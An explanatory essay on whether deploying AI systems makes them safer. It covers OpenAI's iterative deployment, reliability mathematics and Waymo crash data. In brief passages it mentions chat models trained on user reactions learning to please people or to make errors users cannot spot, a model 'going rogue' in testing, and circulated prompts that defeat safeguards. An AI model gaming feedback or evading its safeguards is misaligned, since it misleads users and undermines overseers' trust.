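# Does real-world deployment data make AI systems safer over time?

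## What does it mean to deploy an AI system in order to make it safer?

Deploy-to-learn is the argument that releasing an AI system makes it, or its successors, safer because its use reveals failures that the developer can then fix. Companies that build driverless cars, recommender systems (the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees next) and chat models have all made this argument. Test tracks and hired testers can produce only some of the situations a system will meet, and public use exposes it to the rest. The argument is contentious because the public also bears the consequences of the failures.

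This learning uses deployment data, meaning records of a system's use by real people or on real roads. The data include logs, incident reports and user reactions. Developers can use reactions such as clicks, watch time and thumbs-up ratings for training or ranking.

### How OpenAI states the claim

Since 2022, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published versions of the argument that deploying AI systems helps make them safer. It now calls this practice iterative deployment. In June 2020, it began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive a reply. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that deployment in that period taught its staff "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse.

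OpenAI's main evidence was misuse it had not expected. It had prepared for covert political influence campaigns and malware, but then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This is decent evidence that deployment reveals kinds of misuse that planners overlook, but not that misuse became rarer, because OpenAI reported neither how much use it had monitored to find those actors nor an estimate of how many it missed.

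A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the point more generally. It said there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so learning from real-world use is "a critical component" of making systems safer over time. The company said it released new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a steadily wider group of people. It had also spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before its public release, so it was presenting real-world use as one necessary part of safety work among several.

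The boldest version of this claim dates from early 2025. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, which would make today's systems useful mainly for practising caution. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead described AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This conclusion depends heavily on progress being continuous, because lessons from one system help with the next only as far as the two are alike.

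OpenAI gave two further reasons for releasing early, that society gets time to adapt and that people get the benefits. Those may be good reasons, but they would hold even if nobody repaired anything, so they are not part of deploy-to-learn. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, relied on the adaptation argument in his latest restatement, *Our principles*. He wrote that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, and added that iterative deployment is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

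### The dispute over GPT-2

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI illustrated its change of mind with GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. The company at first withheld the full model for fear of malicious use, then released a partial version, and released the rest months later. OpenAI said people act this way when they expect a sudden jump and therefore treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

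Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, took part in the discussions about the GPT-2 release and rejected OpenAI's account of it. Nolan (2025) quotes his replies in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the handling of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive abruptly. He was more worried that OpenAI's account made concerns look alarmist and shifted the burden of proof, so that only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" would justify holding a model back. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

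Brundage, who is listed first on the 2022 post, does not oppose learning from use. He and OpenAI disagree about what to do by default when there is little evidence, as in 2019, when nobody knew what malicious users would do with GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalls that critics demanded the immediate open release of the full model. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test its worry while it could still turn the model off, and the worry proved unfounded. Given that outcome, Altman calls the worry "misplaced", though he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

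Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A harmless outcome shows that the danger was absent, but it does not show that checking was a mistake. A developer who learns through a staged release that a danger is absent has used deploy-to-learn as its proponents recommend. Mowshowitz also argues that iterative deployment is good only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop, a condition that the 2025 statement treats lightly.

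The dispute has sharpened as models have become more capable. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, left the company in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over". He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson argues that trial and error makes failures inevitable and that their stakes grow with the technology. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, though that example bears more on how the company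 contains its models than on what it learns from the public. His general objection could hold even if deployment teaches developers a great deal, because the failures they learn from could do too much harm.

### The loop from use to release

Deploying an AI system makes it safer only if six steps happen in order: people use the system, someone detects a failure, someone works out its cause, engineers fix it, they check the fix, and they release the new version. The cycle then repeats. If any step fails, the learning stops, though developers can still release new versions.

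Deployment can reveal a failure only if someone uses the system in a way that triggers it. OpenAI first released both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a series of models tuned to follow instructions, as private betas with few users. A small group limits the harm, but it may not include the people whose requests would expose the failure, such as a teenager in crisis or a professional fraudster.

Next, somebody has to notice the failure. A car crash is obvious, but a user who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may be satisfied with the answer. OpenAI at first designed its detection systems around the misuse it anticipated, an approach that can easily miss other problems. Its 2022 post ends with the question of which incidents the company might "still be failing to detect and anticipate".

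A developer can detect a problem and still misdiagnose its cause. Because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand, OpenAI inferred that long outputs were the danger and capped the length of GPT-3's replies. After a pilot study that allowed long outputs, it concluded that the caps had "little effect on policy violations" and came to suspect short posts that amplify misleading content instead. The caps had shortened the text but targeted the wrong cause. The episode also counts in favour of the loop, because a trial with real customers exposed the mistake.

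A repair is a change to the system meant to remove a failure found in use, and it can introduce a new failure. OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise hate speech, erotic content, violence and other breaches of its rules. It used them to remove such text from its training data, and acknowledged that this filtering "can introduce harmful biases". For instance, a filter that deletes every page containing a slur might delete pages where people targeted by the slur describe their lives.

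The check is useful only to the extent that it resembles real use. OpenAI found that existing benchmarks often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions where real users ask for free text, some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and the prompts were often written in a different style from real ones. A replay test, which runs a new version on situations recorded during earlier use before it is released, avoids many of these problems, but it covers only situations that somebody has already recorded.

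At the last step, the lesson has to apply to the system that people will use. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems fit that description. OpenAI concedes part of the point, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems". This limit matters little for a driverless car that receives a small software update, but it matters more for a chat model whose successor is trained differently, because engineers may have to find and repair the same fault again.

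### Three statements that sound alike

When a developer says that deployment has made a system safer, the words can cover any of these:

- The system is safer than what it replaces.
- The system is getting safer per unit of use.
- The system is getting safer because of deployment data.

Only the last of them is deploy-to-learn, and it is the hardest to show. Telling them apart requires measuring exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure.

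An invented example shows how one of these statements can be true while another is false. A city replaces human-driven delivery vans, which have four injury crashes per million miles, with automated ones.

| Year | Exposure (miles) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 million | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 | 1 |

In each of the first two years, the automated vans crash half as often per mile as human drivers did, so they are safer than the alternative. But their crash rate is the same in both years, so there is no improvement that deployment data could have caused. The operator could truthfully advertise that its vans crash less often per mile than human drivers without having learned anything from six million miles. Total crashes rose fivefold, as critics could accurately report, but only because the fleet grew and drove five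 times as many miles.

The strength of a comparison also depends on exposure. The crash rates in the two rows are identical, but the second row is much stronger evidence because it covers more miles. If the automated vans were no better than human drivers, they would have two or fewer crashes in the first million miles about 24% of the time by chance, and ten or fewer in five million miles about 1% of the time.

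In year three the rate halves. The operator may have withdrawn from the city centre to serve only quiet suburbs in daylight. This would change the operating domain, which is the places, conditions and tasks in which a system is allowed to work, and the rate would fall even if nobody had changed the software. If the domain stayed the same but the operator bought better sensors from a supplier, the vans would be safer per mile, but not because of deployment data. Conversely, a fleet that improves while it moves onto harder roads may show a flat rate.

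A failure rate should be measured against the number of chances the system had to fail in that way. For a recommender system these may be views, and for a chat model, conversations. A self-driving van can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one, so that failure should be counted per encounter with a stopped school bus. The rate per mile would fall every summer, when fewer school buses are running, even if the van's driving had not improved.

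OpenAI has made two kinds of safety claim that are easy to confuse. In 2022 it compared its approach with an alternative, saying that it had reduced harms relative to a more hands-off approach. In 2023 it reported an improvement over time: GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. The request is a sensible unit for measuring this. But GPT-4 was a new model, and OpenAI had spent half a year on safety work before releasing it. The figure does not separate the effect of that work from the effect of anything OpenAI learned from users. It also combines grave and mild violations.

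Failures differ in severity and frequency. A serious failure causes, or could readily cause, death, grave injury or comparable harm. A common failure is of a kind that appears many times in ordinary use, and a tail failure is of a kind so rare that most of its instances have not yet been seen. If a chat service has ten million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations appears 10,000 times daily, which gives engineers plenty of examples to study. Suppose the service also has a thousand kinds of serious failure, each occurring once in ten billion conversations. Any one kind appears about once in three years, but together they produce about one serious incident a day, and for months nearly every incident will be of a kind the staff haven't seen before. How much of that risk they can remove by fixing one kind at a time has to be worked out mathematically, but the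 example shows that a steep fall in common failures can leave the gravest risk almost unchanged.

### Finding faults and training on reactions

Developers use deployment data in two ways. One is fault-finding, in which someone uses records of use to find a possible failure and judges it by a standard that does not depend on the user's approval, such as a traffic law, a content policy, or the facts. The other is to train the system to earn more clicks or thumbs-up ratings. User reactions then become the standard, and the system can learn to please people in ways that do them no good.

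Companies tend to mention finding faults and training on user data together. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says, "We use real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful." The company's 2023 statement likewise describes monitoring for misuse and says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. One example in that statement could be either. OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that answers users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving its accuracy. If staff checked the flags against the facts, users were finding faults. If the flags went straight into training, the model was learning to avoid being flagged, which it could do by giving accurate answers or by making errors that users cannot spot.

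## How much risk can be removed by fixing failures found in use?

Fixing the failures found in use removes most of the risk if a few faults cause most of it, but very little if the risk is spread across thousands of rare faults. A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is what happens when someone's use triggers it. Frequently triggered faults show up early, so engineers get the chance to repair them, but a very rare fault can stay hidden for years, even in a large fleet. Software engineers have worked out how quickly use and repair reduce the failure rate of conventional programs, and much of their reasoning also applies to newer systems.

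### The highest failure rate to expect after repairs

In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published a formula for the highest failure rate that engineers should expect from a program after a period of use and repair. The formula uses only the number of faults at the start and the length of use. Their 2002 paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, repeats the derivation.

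Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it gets through t hours without causing a failure is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. In that case it is still in the program and still causes failures at rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore:

λe^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ contributes little, because engineers have almost certainly removed it by then. A fault with a very low λ also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is largest in between, where its derivative with respect to λ is zero:

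e^(−λt) − λte^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

Substituting λ = 1/t into the expression gives 1/(et). A single fault's expected contribution to the failure rate can't exceed this, whatever its rate, so the limit for N faults is N/(et). For example, a program that began with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should fail at most about once every 272 hours on average.

The most troublesome fault is therefore one that would cause, on average, about one failure in the period of use so far. There is a 63% chance that it has already caused a failure and been fixed, and a 37% chance that it is still there with its full failure rate. The limit averages over these two outcomes, so it is a poor guide to the risk in a particular system with one serious fault.

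Under the formula, ten times the exposure cuts the limit to a tenth, even if nobody knows which faults exist, which is encouraging for deploy-to-learn. But the limit is also proportional to N. Engineers can roughly estimate N for a conventional program from its number of lines of code. They can't do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained numbers and it has no comparable lines to count.

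The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- Somebody detects every failure, and engineers repair the fault at once.
- Each repair works and leaves the failure rates of the other faults unchanged.
- People go on using the system in the same way, so each fault keeps its rate.
- No two faults cause the same failure, so their rates add up.

### When the rare faults are the serious ones

Even if all four assumptions hold, repairs can leave most of the serious risk in place. Suppose a system has ten common faults, each causing a failure once every 10,000 hours on average, and 10,000 rare faults, each causing a failure once every 100 million hours on average. People then use it for 100,000 hours.

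For each common fault, λt is 10 and e^(−10) is about 0.00005, so virtually all the common faults are gone. For each rare fault, λt is 0.001 and e^(−0.001) is about 0.999, so almost all the rare faults remain.

| | Failures per million hours at the start | Failures per million hours after 100,000 hours of use | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten common faults | 1,000 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 rare faults | 100 | 99.90 | 0.1% |
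| All faults | 1,100 | 99.95 | 91% |

Suppose the common faults make a car brake awkwardly and the rare ones make it hit people. Over the 100,000 hours, the system caused about ten serious failures, each from a different fault. Engineers repaired all ten faults, but about 9,990 of the rare ones remain. The developer can truthfully announce that failures have fallen by 91%, but the rate of serious failures has fallen by only 0.1%, too little to detect in any crash record.

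Halving the serious failure rate would take about 69 million hours and 5,000 serious failures, because each fault has to cause one before anyone repairs it. The formula N/(et) isn't reassuring here either. After 100,000 hours, it gives about 37,000 failures per million hours, more than 30 times the system's initial rate.

The example assumes that every rare fault is serious and every common one is minor. If rare faults were no more likely to be serious than common ones, serious failures would also fall by about 91%. But serious faults are probably rare at launch, because developers are most likely to have removed the common serious ones already. For example, a car that hit a pedestrian every day in testing would not be released to the public.

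### How much of the risk is in the tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that driving has this kind of structure. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary test programmes, each a billion miles long. In both, the car starts out meeting an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each turning up once in 100 million miles, so its engineers see every surprise about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only 1% of them, and after they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

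The two cars start with the same failure rate, so a developer cannot predict from that rate alone how much a billion miles of repairs will improve safety. Koopman worries that real roads are more like the second case, with a heavy tail, meaning so many rare kinds of event that together they account for much of the risk. In the abstract of his position paper, included in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process" may in that case never reach acceptable safety. He presented this as a hypothesis.

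Koopman's more recent restatement, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives a reason to expect so many kinds of rare situation. A rare situation can be a new combination of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a movable pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Training data will include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination.

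Koopman thinks companies have in effect conceded his point by employing remote assistants, people who advise a car when its software cannot determine what to do. These assistants can prevent harm from an unrepaired fault, provided the car detects that it needs help. Better assistants could therefore lower a company's crash rate even if its software had not improved through use.

The best-known measurements of how failures are distributed across faults come from conventional software. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), the reports dated from 1975 to 1980, and a third of them concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Customers could find such rare faults because many of them were running the software. If 5,000 machines are in constant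 use, a fault that causes a failure on average once every 5,000 years per machine will cause about one failure a year.

Adams's figure is a share of faults, not of failures, so it supports Koopman less strongly than it appears to. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that Adams also found that only about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. Ladkin confuses faults with failures when he infers that finding the more frequent two-thirds of faults would deal with at most two-thirds of failures. In IBM's software, it would have dealt with nearly all of them.

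Later work is consistent with this. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, gathered evidence that the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. They suggest this is because a program reaches a given piece of code only after a series of branches, so the branch probabilities multiply. In data from several IBM products, including data Adams collected, the natural logarithms of the failure rates had a standard deviation of around 3. In a distribution that wide, the most frequent 2% of faults account for about 83% of the initial failure rate, and the rarest third for about 0.03%.

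On this evidence, fixing failures found in use should remove most failures from a conventional program, though progress slows. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Engineers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one reduces the failure rate less.

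It is hard to know how far these results apply to driverless cars and chat models. Adams counted failures without weighting them by harm, and his data left out any fault that no customer reported. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. The rare cases in IBM's programs came from the programs' own branching code, whereas many of the rare cases in driving come from the world outside the car. So Koopman's heavy tail is plausible for driving, but Adams's data don't establish it.

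### Estimating what nobody has seen

The operator of a real fleet could get some idea of which of Koopman's two cases it faces from how often its failures repeat. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

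Suppose a fleet records 60 failures over a period in which nobody changes the software:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Braking hard for steam | 20 |
| Blocking a driveway | 12 |
| Stopping too far from the kerb | 8 |
| Taking the wrong lane at a roundabout | 4 |
| Two other kinds | 2 each |
| Twelve other kinds | 1 each |

Twelve kinds appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 12/60, or 20%. Even if engineers perfectly repaired all 18 kinds in the table, about a fifth of the failure rate would remain. Suppose four of the 60 failures were serious, each of a different kind. For serious failures alone, the estimate is 4/4, or 100%. Four failures are far too few for a precise figure, but nothing in this record suggests that repairing those four kinds would noticeably reduce the risk of serious failures.

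The estimate is closely related to Bishop and Bloomfield's formula. In t hours without repairs, a fault with rate λ causes exactly one failure with probability λte^(−λt). Dividing by t gives λe^(−λt), which is the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours of use and repair. So the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the hours of use, estimates the failure rate that would remain after repairing every fault seen so far. In the example with 10,000 rare faults, about ten of them appear exactly once in 100,000 hours, which correctly gives 100 failures per million hours.

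The method has two practical weaknesses. First, its result depends on how staff group failures into kinds. If they file every pedestrian incident under "failed to yield", the search for a fleet's failures looks much closer to complete. Second, failures need a chance to repeat. If engineers repair each fault as soon as it appears, nearly every kind will appear only once, so they need records from before the repairs.

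When no serious failure has occurred in n miles, the usual rule of three puts the true rate probably below 3/n per mile. If the rate is p per mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Deaths will occur in practice, however, and measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8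 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure. Police and other records showed 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would give the same level of confidence. A company may therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving. A public fleet of 10,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, so deployment can supply evidence that a test fleet cannot, which helps explain the appeal of releasing early. But the calculation covers only whether the fatality rate is low enough. Showing that the rate is falling generally takes even more miles, because it requires comparing two uncertain rates.

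### Where the assumptions fail

Real systems break the assumptions behind Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, mostly in ways that make learning from use slower than the formula suggests.

Developers keep releasing new versions, and the fixes in them can introduce new faults. Hatton cites evidence that one in seven corrections to conventional software was faulty. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that faults introduced by repairs produce a "saw-tooth" pattern, in which the failure rate drops, jumps and drops again. If the new faults resemble the old ones, they only slow progress, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

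Retraining a neural network is a bigger change than correcting a line of code, because it can alter behaviour unrelated to the original failure. Miles driven by the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one. If the rule of three is applied strictly, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero with every release.

The operating domain also grows. Bishop gives the example of a tiny program with two branches of equal length, one of which has handled 99% of runs. If use then shifts to an even split, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold, because the rarely used branch still has faults that had little chance to show up. The limit does not rise at all if use is evenly split from the start and later shifts towards one branch. By the same logic, a fleet that has driven 99% of its miles in dry weather provides little information about faults that appear in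 snow, however many miles it has driven in total. A developer could reduce this problem by collecting more data in conditions that are rare now but will be common after an expansion.

Adversaries change failure rates on purpose. Koopman's 2018 slides include an image of a bus that a vision system stopped recognising after researchers made tiny changes to the pixels. A car would almost never meet that exact pattern by chance, but an attacker can produce it at will. Similarly, a strangely worded request that defeats a chat model's safeguards may come up by chance in only one in a billion conversations, but once somebody posts it online, the failure can happen daily. For misuse, the past failure rate is therefore a weak guide to the future rate, even when the system has not changed.

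Finally, many failures escape notice, or nobody can work out what caused them. Hatton describes an Airbus A320 that had trouble with its landing gear in August 1988. The pilots' display showed a string of warnings, the last of them for a nonexistent fire in the toilets. At least one more such incident followed in November, and a fix took another nine months.

Bishop and Bloomfield allow for such delays. If a fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, the limit becomes Nd/(et), as though people had used the system for only t/d hours. If d is 100 in the example with two groups of faults, the failure rate from even the common faults falls by only about 10% in the first 100,000 hours. Such a long delay could be realistic for a chat model, since users may not recognise a wrong answer. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of failure, it will be missing from the record however much people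 use the system.

### Removing many faults with one repair

The argument so far assumes that each repair removes only one fault. This may be too pessimistic, mainly because learned systems generalise. Retraining a neural network on one failure may also improve its behaviour in many similar situations, including some that nobody has encountered yet.

Koopman is sceptical overall, but his team's work offers an example of how one fix might prevent several kinds of failure. The team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Road workers in yellow vests and children in yellow raincoats would look like separate problems in an incident log, but adding pictures of people in yellow could plausibly fix both. In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Koopman also accepts that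 developers can use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help.

The two-group example can show how much repairs would need to generalise. Suppose that the 10,000 rare faults form families, and that one repair removes a whole family. A family of 100 faults causes failures 100 times as often as one of its members does, so engineers find it sooner, and their repair removes all 100 faults.

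| Rare faults removed by each repair | Fall in the failure rate from rare faults after 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A repair that covers 100 faults has the same effect as 100 times the exposure. Repairs that generalise broadly would therefore answer much of Koopman's argument, but repairs that generalise only modestly would barely reduce the serious risk in this example.

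A few examples of a rare failure may not produce broad improvement. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe how ordinary driving data can obscure the rare events that matter. To train a network, developers adjust its parameters in small steps, and they estimate the direction of each step by averaging over a batch of examples. In Liu and Feng's model, uneventful driving adds only random noise to that average. If one example in a million is critical to safety, under a simplifying assumption the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if developers used only the critical examples.

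Their calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to select the critical examples and train on those. They stress that these should include near misses as well as crashes, since the network needs examples of what worked. This favours large deployments, because a fleet will have many more near misses than deaths and can learn from them without waiting for people to die. But somebody has to recognise the near misses, and a car that failed to detect a pedestrian may not record that anything happened.

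*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), published on the website of the driving-systems company Mobileye, is more pessimistic. In its model, a rare case makes up a proportion p of the training examples. Over T training steps, the useful signal about that case grows in proportion to pT. Common examples often have several correct answers, of which the data show only one, and this adds noise that grows in proportion to the square root of T. The signal stands out from the noise only when T is at least proportional to 1/p², so a case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

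This is a useful warning against simply collecting more miles, but it does not refute the optimistic reply. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the correct answer for each rare case to be arbitrary, so learning one case need not help with any other. Their model therefore leaves out the similarity between cases that generalisation depends on. Training in their model also uses data in their natural proportions, whereas a developer can give rare cases extra weight. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the article ends by directing readers to the company's own way around the problem.

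The real world probably contains both sorts of rare case. People in yellow clothing all call for the same behaviour, since the car should avoid hitting any of them. The two stop signs look alike but call for different behaviour, so a network that generalises from one to the other will make a new mistake. A developer can find out how far a repair generalises by keeping some variants of the failure out of the retraining data and testing the new version on them.

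## Have driverless cars crashed less as their fleets drove more?

Waymo offers the best available test of whether a driverless fleet gets safer as it drives more. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but it is much less clear that their crash rate is still falling. The newest figures show almost no improvement once they are adjusted for the streets where the cars drove.

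### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo reports its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

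| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the hub's published rates, percentages and mileages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

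Those human figures involve some judgement. Waymo starts from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate by almost half, because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury figures don't include it, so the large gap between Waymo and human drivers doesn't depend on it.

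Empty trips also lower Waymo's injury rate, since a taxi driving to its next customer has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. Until mid-2025, those reports included even trivial contact that human drivers would rarely report to the police, such as a car scraping its underside when entering a car park.

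The researchers therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree. Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and other irrelevant cases left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 across all companies. The researchers judged 22% of them possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 possibly reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

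| Area | Waymo hub: fewer injury crashes | IIHS: fewer police-reportable crashes | IIHS: fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% | 77% |
| All areas | 82% | 68% | 81% |

Much of the large gap between the two analyses' San Francisco results comes from comparing different outcomes. The 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property. Waymo (2025) points out in its release notes that California's police records systematically miss property-damage crashes. The IIHS figures are consistent with this. Of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, 53% injured somebody, compared with 29% in Phoenix, though Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports explains part of the difference. Missing human crashes make human drivers look safer, so 35% is probably too low.

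For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco reductions are 76% in the IIHS study and 90% on Waymo's hub. The remaining difference comes mainly from the human crash rate, which is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 on the hub. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive, and did not correct for unreported injuries. Waymo did correct for them, and concentrated on the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. This choice of streets makes the comparison fairer but more dependent on modelling. The IIHS figure is based on only five Waymo injury crashes, so chance could also explain some of the gap.

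Both analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the human drivers they replace on these streets, but the cars could have been that safe from the start.

### Has the crash rate fallen?

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has changed little as its mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo (2024) reported 73% fewer at 22 million miles. Waymo's safety hub showed 82% fewer at 170.7 million miles and still shows 82% at 271.3 million.

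These percentages are a poor guide to the trend, however. In October 2024, Waymo changed how it identified injuries and how it matched human driving to its own routes, so the early figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones. The hub's figures are also cumulative, so old miles dilute any recent change. If Waymo's injury rate had halved in the first six months of 2026, the headline reduction would have risen only from 82% to about 84%.

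Subtracting an earlier edition of Waymo's hub from a later one isolates the newest miles. The earlier edition covers everything up to December 2025 but leaves out Atlanta, so the table compares the other four cities before and after that date.

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million | |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 | |
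| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 | −18% (−40% to +13%) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 | 30 | |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 | +16% (−27% to +83%) |
| Serious-injury or fatal crashes | 3 | 0 | Too few to estimate |

Injury crashes became less frequent and airbag crashes more frequent, but chance could easily explain both changes. The calculation assumes that Waymo did not reclassify older crashes between the two editions.

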